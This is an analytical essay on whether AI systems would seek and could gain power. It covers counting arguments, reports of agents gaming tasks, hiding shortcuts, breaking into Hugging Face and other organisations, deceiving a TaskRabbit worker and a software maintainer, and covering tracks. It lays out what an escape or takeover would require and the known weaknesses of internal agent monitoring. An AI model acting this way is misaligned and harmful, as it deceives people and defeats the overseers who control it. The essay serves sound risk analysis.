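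David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), raises five challenges to the leading theorems. Thorstad also separates several claims called instrumental convergence: that power would make an agent's aims easier to achieve, that the agent is likely to pursue power, and that it is likely to do so to the point of disempowering humanity. Similarly, more money would help most people get what they want, and many try to earn more, but very few rob a bank to get it.

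Defenders have partly answered the objection that real systems aren't random. In *Power-seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents*, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, rather than every imaginable goal. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent would still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. The answer is only partial because the result still needs an assumption about which of those goals training tends to produce.

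### Counting possible aims

That assumption is also central to a dispute about counting arguments. Carlsmith discussed the best-known one in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A model might behave well in training because it has the aims its developers intended, or because it has some other aim and is behaving well so that it can pursue that aim later. There are many more possible aims of the second kind, so the argument is that a model that behaves well is more likely to have one of those.

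Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would falsely imply that neural networks almost never work on new examples. For any set of training examples, far more mathematical functions fit those examples and fail on new ones than fit both. Neural networks do work on new examples, because training strongly favours some functions over others.

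Defenders of the counting argument reply that each possibility must be weighted by how likely training is to produce it, for instance by how simple it is. They can add that networks do best on new cases that resemble their training data, and a real opportunity to take power would resemble little in that data. The agent that ran past the coin was a competent network, but it had met a case that differed from its training in a way that mattered.

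Belrose and Pope have the stronger argument about bare counting, because the number of possible bad aims is very little evidence of which aims an AI will have unless we know what training favours. The counting argument still stands if each aim is weighted by how likely training is to produce it, but counting cannot establish those likelihoods, and anyone who knew them would hardly need the count.

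### Models game their tasks

People arguing about AI's aims often conflate three claims: that models game their tasks, that models have lasting aims of their own, and that such aims would include power over people. The strength of the evidence varies widely between these claims.

Developers have observed gaming and now publish figures for it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

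The result can be explained without a hidden scheme. The penalty applied to what the model wrote, and the writing changed more than the behaviour did, as expected if training improves whatever it measures. But the result also suggests that worse problems could be harder to detect. Researchers often read a model's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do, and the run showed that a training mistake can make that reasoning look better than the model's behaviour.

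### Do the aims last?

A model that cheats on a test may have no aim beyond that test. To show that it has a lasting aim of its own, researchers would want to see it pursue the same thing across unrelated tasks, preferably when doing so lowered its score.

The most debated evidence comes from a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill coordinated over several days to break into the company.

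In Stokel-Walker (2026), *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward said that the system did what it was asked, by cheating, and denied that anything had run amok. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, accepted the word "rogue" for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but distinguished this from a model developing malicious goals of its own. Hobbhahn also rejected the idea that the system had merely followed instructions, since hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. Both spoke in July, when public accounts described a single agent, a month before METR reported that many agents had coordinated.

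Gowers goes further, in a passage that Cheung quotes, and takes such incidents to have proved "beyond all reasonable doubt" that AI systems can have the sort of wants that people feared. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) goes further still. It reports that in the summer's incidents, swarms of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and internet access, and investigated their own mortality. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek resources and survival. The paper also describes agents taking self-sacrificial action, which fits the theory because survival is only a means to an agent's aim, and the agent will give it up when something else serves that aim better.

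The Hugging Face incident was an observed case of power-seeking, because the agents broke into another company to do well on a test. Woodward's description understates this. It is much less clear that the agents had an aim that would have lasted beyond the test. Cheung, following METR's account, traces the behaviour to training that made the agents very persistent, and persistence at an assigned task explains a great deal without any further goal. An agent that only wants to pass a test has little use for stolen access once the test is over.

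Nobody in this exchange disputes that the break-in happened. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found the same pattern when it used language models to break down arguments about AI risk in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, and found that the two sides mostly disagreed about forecasts and what causes what, and rarely about present facts. More incidents of the same type may therefore change fewer minds than one would expect, unless they show something about the cause.

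Work on alignment training comes closer to the cause, because it tests whether behaviour learned in one setting carries over to another. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. When the models were then tested on fictional dilemmas of their own, their misbehaviour fell to about zero, although advising someone else is a very different task. Training on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised test scores but made no difference in separate audits.

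These results count against the idea that training can only teach a model to pass tests. They also show that training sometimes does only that, since the most direct method failed to carry over. Jack Lindsey, of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, was less hopeful overall in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

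Poor generalisation both strengthens and weakens the case for power-seeking. Good behaviour in familiar settings is only weak evidence of good behaviour in unfamiliar ones, where a chance to take power would arise. But if the traits that developers try hard to instil stay confined to narrow contexts, unwanted traits that arise by accident may often stay confined too. A model whose tendencies change from one setting to the next is unreliable, but it is not yet the kind of system Yudkowsky and Soares describe, which steadily pursues a single alien aim. It is unclear whether longer tasks and stronger training will make models more consistent. There is some reason to expect this, because developers invest in making models persist at long tasks.

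### Power over people

The third claim, that lasting aims would lead systems to seek power over people, rests mainly on argument. The nearest thing to an observation comes from a 2026 safety evaluation of Claude by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Christiano described in Toronto. As Field reports it, the maintainer of a software project stood in a Claude agent's way. The agent covered its tracks, and a second agent posed as a user of the product to persuade the maintainer that a malicious request was reasonable. This was manipulation of a person, but its purpose was to complete one assigned challenge, and the agent presumably had no further interest in the maintainer.

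Direct tests have also produced reassuring results. Dragan and Popa report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, although in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. In that model, at least, cheating had not visibly led to sabotage of human oversight.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than it looks if the model could tell that it was being tested. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems can become aware of this, and reports his view that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for. A failed test would be strong evidence of a dangerous tendency, but a harmless model and a dangerous one that recognised the test could both pass. Passing is still some evidence of safety, because the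 result misleads only if the model is both dangerous and good at recognising tests, but this evidence weakens as models improve.

Even an AI system that wants something people control might not fight them for it. States have conflicting interests but are at peace most of the time. *AI Survival Stories*, a set of replies by philosophers to their critics, answers that peace between states depends partly on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power. People might have no way to deter an AI system vastly more powerful than they are. The replies also concern failures over thousands of years, a period in which they say states too might cause an extinction-level catastrophe.

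The argument about deterrence can be made more exact. Suppose a system gets value *v* from doing its work as told, *V* from successfully seizing power, and nothing if it tries and fails. If it simply maximises expected value, seizing power is the better choice only when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies

p > v / V

A system whose only aim is to finish one task might, for example, have a 90% chance of finishing if it obeys and a 99% chance if it controls everything it could use. It should then try to seize power only if it is more than about 91% sure of success. If it instead has an open-ended aim, and power would bring it a thousand times as much of what it pursues, a chance of success above 0.1% is enough. The threshold also falls for a system that expects people to retrain or replace it, because obedience is then worth less.

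These numbers are invented, and no one knows whether future systems will weigh their options this way, but they show why people who agree about instrumental convergence can disagree about the danger. People who expect AI systems to have modest aims, tied to particular tasks, can accept that power is useful and still expect the systems almost never to seek it, while those who expect open-ended aims have to rely on keeping *p* extremely small. If METR was right, in its review of Anthropic's risk report, that the present risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that protection will weaken as *p* rises.

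## Could an AI system that sought power succeed?

The chance of success, *p*, depends on what the system can do, what it can get hold of and how people react. To take control of a society against its will, an AI system would need:

- a plan that runs for weeks or months without an error that gives it away
- the skill to break into other people's computers and to get out of its developer's
- people who help it, whether or not they know what they are helping
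- money and computing power
- some way to act in the physical world
- a way to withstand the human response

A system that lacked some of these might still gain them if AI research began to speed itself up, with each model helping to build a much better one. Most scenarios of a fast takeover depend on that.

### Long plans

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks that long.

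A secret plan needs much better odds than one in two. If failures came at a constant rate, a model with a 12-hour horizon would finish a task of *T* hours with probability

0.5^(T/12)

At that rate, an agent would complete a 160-hour task, about a month of full-time human work, roughly once in 10,000 attempts. Real agents do better when they notice and repair their mistakes, and newer models can manage harder tasks. But an agent can't repair a mistake that has already shown its overseers what it is doing.

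In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) indicates that by November METR was also finding research abilities harder to measure.

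Mythos 5's poor choices on the research task were failures of judgement, and a takeover would test judgement severely because an AI system couldn't practise it first. But a plan doesn't have to meet a professional standard to beat defenders who also make mistakes. Researchers have tested models on tasks that take hours or days, so any conclusion about a campaign lasting months is still an extrapolation.

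### Breaking in and getting out

Skill at intrusion is the best-supported item on the list because people have observed it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the open internet. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). None of these tests included the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

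An intrusion can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. Staff found the other, which dated from January 2026, only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by a first pass, and found no other case as serious.

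Permanently escaping its developer's control would be harder for an AI system than breaking into other computers. The system would have to copy its own parameters past the developer's security, find enough chips to run on, and keep anyone from tracing it. Anthropic's four incidents were intrusions into other people's systems, so they are evidence for only part of what a permanent escape would require.

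Hacking can bring in money. In February 2025, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and an AI system with similar skills might do the same. Computing power is harder to steal in bulk, because a frontier data centre costs tens of billions of dollars and its owner would probably notice if an intruder used much of its capacity.

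A system seeking power might therefore do better to stay in its developer's data centres, where the chips already are, and misuse the access it has there. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the models best at coding and research for internal use. If they are right, outsiders will be least able to monitor the most capable systems.

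### Getting people to help

A system that can't act in the physical world itself would need people to act for it. It might need only a few, who could help for money or because they believed a false story. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes an early test in which the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep machines out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Evaluators operated the browser for GPT-4 in this test. In the UK institute's tests, Mythos 5 also tried to trick a software maintainer.

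Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the people an AI system approaches would do what it asks and another 1% would report it. If people decide independently, approaching 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one helper and a 95% chance of being reported at least once. Bribing an engineer to hand over a password risks such a report. Hiring a technician to install an ordinary server may not, because there is nothing odd to report. The TaskRabbit test shows that AI can deceive a person into doing a small job, but the claim that it could build a loyal or unwitting workforce is supported by argument rather than by tests.

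### When AI research speeds itself up

AI systems write code, propose experiments and analyse results for the people who build their successors. If this help makes the next model arrive sooner, and that model helps more, progress could keep accelerating. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s.

What works against the loop is that the easiest improvements come first. Let *x* be the progress made so far and *v* the speed of further progress. In the simplest case,

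v = v₀ × e^((k − h)x)

Here v₀ is the speed at the start, *k* measures how much each unit of progress raises the productivity of research, and *h* measures how much harder it makes the next unit. Progress speeds up when *k* is larger than *h* and slows down when *h* is larger, because diminishing returns then outweigh the productivity gained from each advance.

Suppose each new model makes research 30% more productive while the next improvement becomes 20% harder. After ten models, progress is about 2.2 times as fast as at the start. If the two percentages are swapped, progress slows to about 45% of its original speed. Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on a small difference in numbers that nobody has measured well.

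*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) develops a fuller version of this equation that splits *k* into the gain that better AI could bring to research and the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model. The ratio *k*/*h* works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Improvements multiply when it is above 1 and fade when it is below.

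In this model, adding chips or staff makes progress faster without changing the ratio. Rapid progress therefore does not prove that an explosion is under way, and a real explosion could at first look like an ordinary speed-up. The length of a development cycle also limits the speed, because an improvement helps only once it is in a working successor. If the ratio is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the effect of a small improvement can grow by at most 50% per cycle, or about fivefold a year. If *h* rises as researchers approach the limits of a method, the acceleration eventually ends, though a scientific breakthrough could move those limits.

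### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

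This estimate was based on an internal index of benchmark scores, which had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of building a model, though staff had seen "signs of life".

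Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at the Mythos generation and no other change of pace. The redactions also make it harder to tell how cautious Anthropic's own statements are. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its private estimate was just below two and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

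Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' productivity, as Cotra (2026) shows step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (With each source supplying half of normal progress, 3 × ½ + ½ = 2.)
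2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't speed up, labour has to grow by the square of the desired improvement. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, Cotra puts this at four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the present figure to perhaps ten times.

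Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits. But this is weak confirmation, because METR found earlier that people answering such surveys are often badly calibrated.

Sceptics can also use the same arithmetic. If algorithms and computing power each supply half of normal progress, moving four times as fast requires 49 times the original research labour, and moving ten times as fast requires 361 times, even before accounting for later ideas being harder to find. Companies could never hire that many good researchers. They might be able to run that many copies of a good AI researcher, but the copies would compete with experiments for chips.

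### Will it keep accelerating?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that good ideas generally become harder to find. For example, maintaining the historical growth in the density of computer chips has come to take about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A process can also go only as fast as its slowest necessary part, and it eventually runs into physical limits. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for instance in chess ratings.

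METR's finding weakens one version of this scepticism, that research has so many bottlenecks that AI hardly helps. It doesn't show that acceleration can continue through several orders of magnitude, which Thorstad mainly denies, since a year at double speed produces only two years of ordinary progress. The doubling also doesn't measure the ratio of *k* to *h*, which would take data from several successive generations of models.

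Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reaches a similar position from a more sympathetic starting point. Davidson thinks model improvements now add far more research labour than expected, but is much less sure how far extra labour can substitute for computing power. The assessment counts against the view that labour barely helps without faster growth in chips, but doesn't test the more moderate view that a chip shortage will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way".

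Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they now expect AI that can replace a company's whole human research staff in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They estimate that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. This surprise is a reason to take the acceleration seriously, but also to treat any new date as uncertain, since they have no firm explanation of where the model went wrong. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano has said a takeover is possible within six to twelve months.

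In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them (80%) named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Those staff see more of the relevant evidence, but they chose to work on the technology, as did most of the people they talk to every day. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and some were invited because they had published on AI self-improvement, so the 80% figure doesn't describe the whole field.

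### From intelligence to power

Even a runaway research loop would produce only a very capable AI system on somebody's computers. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, distinguishes three outcomes people imagine from there. The system might be a stronger version of today's AI, which breaks into computer systems and proves theorems but stays in the digital world. It might act directly in the physical world by running factories and robots. Or it might think in terms so foreign that people couldn't understand what it was doing. Conitzer doubts that anyone has a good argument for expecting one of these over the others, which helps explain why people who agree about the loop still disagree about whether AI could take over.

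The main argument that a takeover would fail is that AI depends on people. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, and these depend on power stations, mines and chip factories that employ enormous numbers of workers. People who lose control of a system can cut its power, and a system that disabled the people who supply it would also disable itself. Much useful knowledge can also be gained only slowly, through contact with the world. In an Anthropic essay that Conitzer quotes, Favaro and Clark write, "More intelligence can't learn what a drug does over decades of use."

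Those who expect intelligence to lead to power reply that the system doesn't need to replace human workers at first, because it can pay or deceive them. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with several hundred soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, used this conquest and two others as precedents for an AI takeover. But Cortés had many thousands of Indigenous allies with their own reasons to fight the Aztecs, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. The case supports the claim that a small force can win by exploiting other people's conflicts, but not the idea that superior intelligence is enough, since nobody has shown that the Spanish were more intelligent.

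Unlike Cortés, an AI system could copy itself. Thousands of copies could work around the clock and share what they learned, and METR's account of the Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can coordinate for days. Copies also help defenders. Anthropic, for example, has used Claude to check millions of transcripts. It is less clear that the defenders' copies would be reliable, because a model with the same aims as the attacker might overlook the attacker's actions.

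Dependence on human labour also matters less if the system can wait. Companies are already building robots and automated laboratories, and a system could behave well until these removed its need for people. Waiting is risky, since the developer might retrain or replace the system. Dependence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a sudden takeover would succeed in the next year or two, but a weaker one once companies have automated their factories for commercial reasons.

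There is little evidence about how people would respond to an AI system that was resisting them. Developers have stopped individual incidents, but usually after the event, and the agents involved were trying to complete a task, not preparing for a long conflict. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, in a three-week exercise, found vulnerabilities in the system that OpenAI used until July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the system in actual use. The early stages of a response have therefore had some testing, but claims about whether people could shut down a determined system running in many places rest on argument.

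### When safety depends on weakness

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It separately argues that a severe, hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The company considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if such a misalignment did exist.

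METR assessed this part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

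The consequence is easiest to see as a product:

risk = P(capable) × P(tries, if capable) × P(safeguards fail, if it tries)

With invented values of 1%, 10% and 50% for the three factors, the risk is 0.05%. If the system were certain to be capable and the other two factors stayed the same, the risk would rise a hundredfold, to 5%. The last factor would probably rise too, because a more capable system is better at evading safeguards.

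METR's reviews of a related risk, that AI would automate research and development, show how quickly the first factor can weaken. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed that catastrophe by this route was very unlikely with Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models. It relied on outside evidence that the model couldn't do the work, and judged Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Six months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

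A safety case that depends on a model being too weak to take power therefore has to be renewed for each model, and it can fail even if the model's aims don't change. To replace it, a developer would need good evidence that a capable model wouldn't try to take power, or that safeguards would stop it if it did. How long developers will have to gather that evidence is uncertain. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation of its own analysis.

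## Could people lose control without any AI system seizing it?

People could lose control without an AI takeover if governments, companies and individuals keep handing work and decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. A takeover requires an AI system that seeks power and can get it, but the careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Gradual disempowerment* that this other loss of control could happen even if developers stopped AI systems from seeking power.

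### When institutions stop needing people

The best-known version of the argument is *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025). The paper begins with two reasons why large institutions serve people. The first is explicit control, which people exercise by voting and choosing what to buy. The second is dependence. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, a company needs workers, and a song or an idea spreads only if people pass it on. Rulers and managers who treat these people too badly get less out of them, even if the law allows such treatment.

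From there the argument runs as follows:

1. AI systems learn to do the work better or more cheaply than people.
2. Institutions that use them outcompete those that don't, so their use spreads.
3. Strikes, emigration and refusals to serve lose their force, because nobody needs the people involved.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies with few employees can spend their profits lobbying against taxes, media written by AI can make handing over decisions seem normal, and a government that doesn't need its citizens' work has less reason to protect their incomes.
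5. When people want to reverse the process, they no longer have the means.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, applies this to democracy. In an interview summarised by Wilbin, he calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration" and says it arose because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI systems alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work departs from human values, important work could drift away from what people want even while people still do some of it. The study looked for loss of influence in individual conversations, which it distinguishes from permanent, structural loss, so its evidence bears only on the early steps of the causal chain.

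### A state that no longer needs wages

Suppose a democracy gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, and AI then takes over most of the work. Only some of the steps from there to a permanent loss of control have precedents.

1. **AI replaces most paid work.** This has no precedent on such a scale. Earlier machines took over particular jobs, and most people eventually found others.
2. **The state lives on taxes from AI companies instead of wages.** Oil states are a partial precedent.
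3. **The government pays less attention to its citizens.** Oil states are again the precedent, but a disputed one.
4. **AI systems replace soldiers, police and officials.** This has no precedent.
5. **Citizens try to replace the government and fail.** This has happened many times, including in former democracies.
6. **Nobody ever reverses it.** This has no precedent.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the comparison with oil, citing Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that live on oil revenue and so have little incentive to look after their people. It recommends taxing the use of AI soon, before governments lose their reason to do so. But its claim that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on subsidies and public jobs. Those two countries are better examples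 of how people can be fairly comfortable and still have very little say.

Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and it stayed one. That suggests it matters whether democracy or the revenue comes first, and today's democracies would have their institutions in place before AI revenue arrived. But Norway is an incomplete test, because its government still needs Norwegians to work, pay tax and serve in the army.

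The comparison with oil understates the danger at the fourth link. Even a ruler with unlimited oil money needs people to carry out orders, and they can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A government whose police and army were AI systems would not face that kind of refusal, unless developers had trained the systems to refuse.

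### Collapse and chaos

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, society keeps running, and might even grow richer, while people lose their influence over it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a route that ends in collapse. Kasirzadeh calls a catastrophe decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems, each affecting a limited part of society, cause smaller disruptions that make one another worse. These gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from.

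In Kasirzadeh's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have ruined public debate, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh acknowledges that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, but argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can become a global one, as COVID-19 did. This explains how the damage would spread but not why recovery would fail. Connections also let countries help each other, as when COVID-19 vaccines developed in a few countries went to many others. World output was back above its 2019 level by 2021.

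Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos*, written in early 2025, compresses a similar story into a few years. In its scenario, at least three developers are within six months of one another. Their models are aligned well enough to be extremely useful, but nobody knows how to align a superintelligence reliably, and getting from these models to one takes between six months and three years. Companies, governments and armed forces make hurried decisions that are each understandable given their incentives. Then something goes irreversibly wrong. It could be a takeover by a rogue AI, but it could also be a war, an engineered pandemic, or a seizure of power by a company or a country.

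This scenario is hard to prevent because it has so many possible triggers. If five independent triggers each had a 4% chance of causing catastrophe, the total risk would be about 18%, and eliminating one of them would lower it only to 15%. Having many triggers also makes the scenario hard to test, since almost any crisis would seem to confirm it. Hobbhahn calls it unsatisfying because it doesn't make clear what to work on. Hobbhahn also presents it as the median way for a catastrophe to happen, not as the median future.

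### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they portray the public as too passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. Jedlička also doubts that the loss of control would be "global and permanent", because the United States, China and the European Union have such different institutions.

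People would fight over the process, as the objection shows, but they might not win. The machine-breakers lost, and Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of their revolts were often short-lived. Some of the mechanisms Jedlička lists would also help to entrench AI. People who earn their living from the industry could become "AI-loyalists" who defend it, and early technical choices can be hard to undo. A violent struggle over AI would not be reassuring either, since it would add to the kind of pressure that Hobbhahn describes.

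Another objection is that people have both the legal rights and the selfish motives to keep their power. Voters still have their votes and shareholders still have their shares. They could also ask AI systems how a proposed change would affect their influence, and honest systems would tell them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson guesses that these chains are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Davidson adds that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement.

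Proponents answer that legal power can outlast real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. The example gives them only limited support, because English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him in 1649, and James II lost the throne in 1688.

The proponents have a better answer in competition. Suppose one group lets AI systems make its decisions and a rival requires people to approve each one. If approval takes days and the AI decides in seconds, the rival may fall behind. How much this matters depends on how much oversight holds a group back and on what happens to those who fall behind. If oversight reduced growth by one percentage point a year, the first group would be about 35% larger after 30 years than a rival that started at the same size. A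 country could tolerate that gap, but a company in a highly competitive market might not survive it, and an army that was slower in battle might lose.

Critics also say that a slow process leaves time to correct it. Let *d* be the share of their remaining influence that people lose each year, and *m* the share of their original influence that they need to force a reform. The time they have is

T = ln(m) / ln(1 − d)

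If people lose 5% of their remaining influence each year and need half of their original influence to pass a reform, they have about 13.5 years. They would be too late if they took ten years to recognise the problem and five more to pass the reform. At a loss of 2% a year, they would have about 34 years. These numbers are invented to illustrate that a slower loss helps only if people notice it soon enough. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest that they might not, because each decision to delegate can be reasonable while the combined effect weakens the institutions through which people could object.

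So far, governments have kept the power to intervene. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on June 12, 2026. A state that can do this has not lost control of its AI companies, although restricting foreigners' access is not the same as protecting its own citizens' influence.

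### What forecasters expect of democracy

The same survey, which the institute ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked AI experts and superforecasters how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), which rates countries' democracies every year, currently classifies two of them as authoritarian, China and Russia. With no assumption about AI, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected about two in 2040 as well.

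The institute also asked what would happen if AI progress were rapid, meaning that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. In that case, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040, making at least four authoritarian states in the top ten, and a 5% chance of five or more. The eight democracies are the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada.

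The two forecasts don't show how much of the 25% is due to rapid AI progress, because someone who expects the number to stay at two can still believe there is a substantial chance of four. The probability of both rapid progress and a rise to four is the 25% multiplied by the chance of rapid progress.

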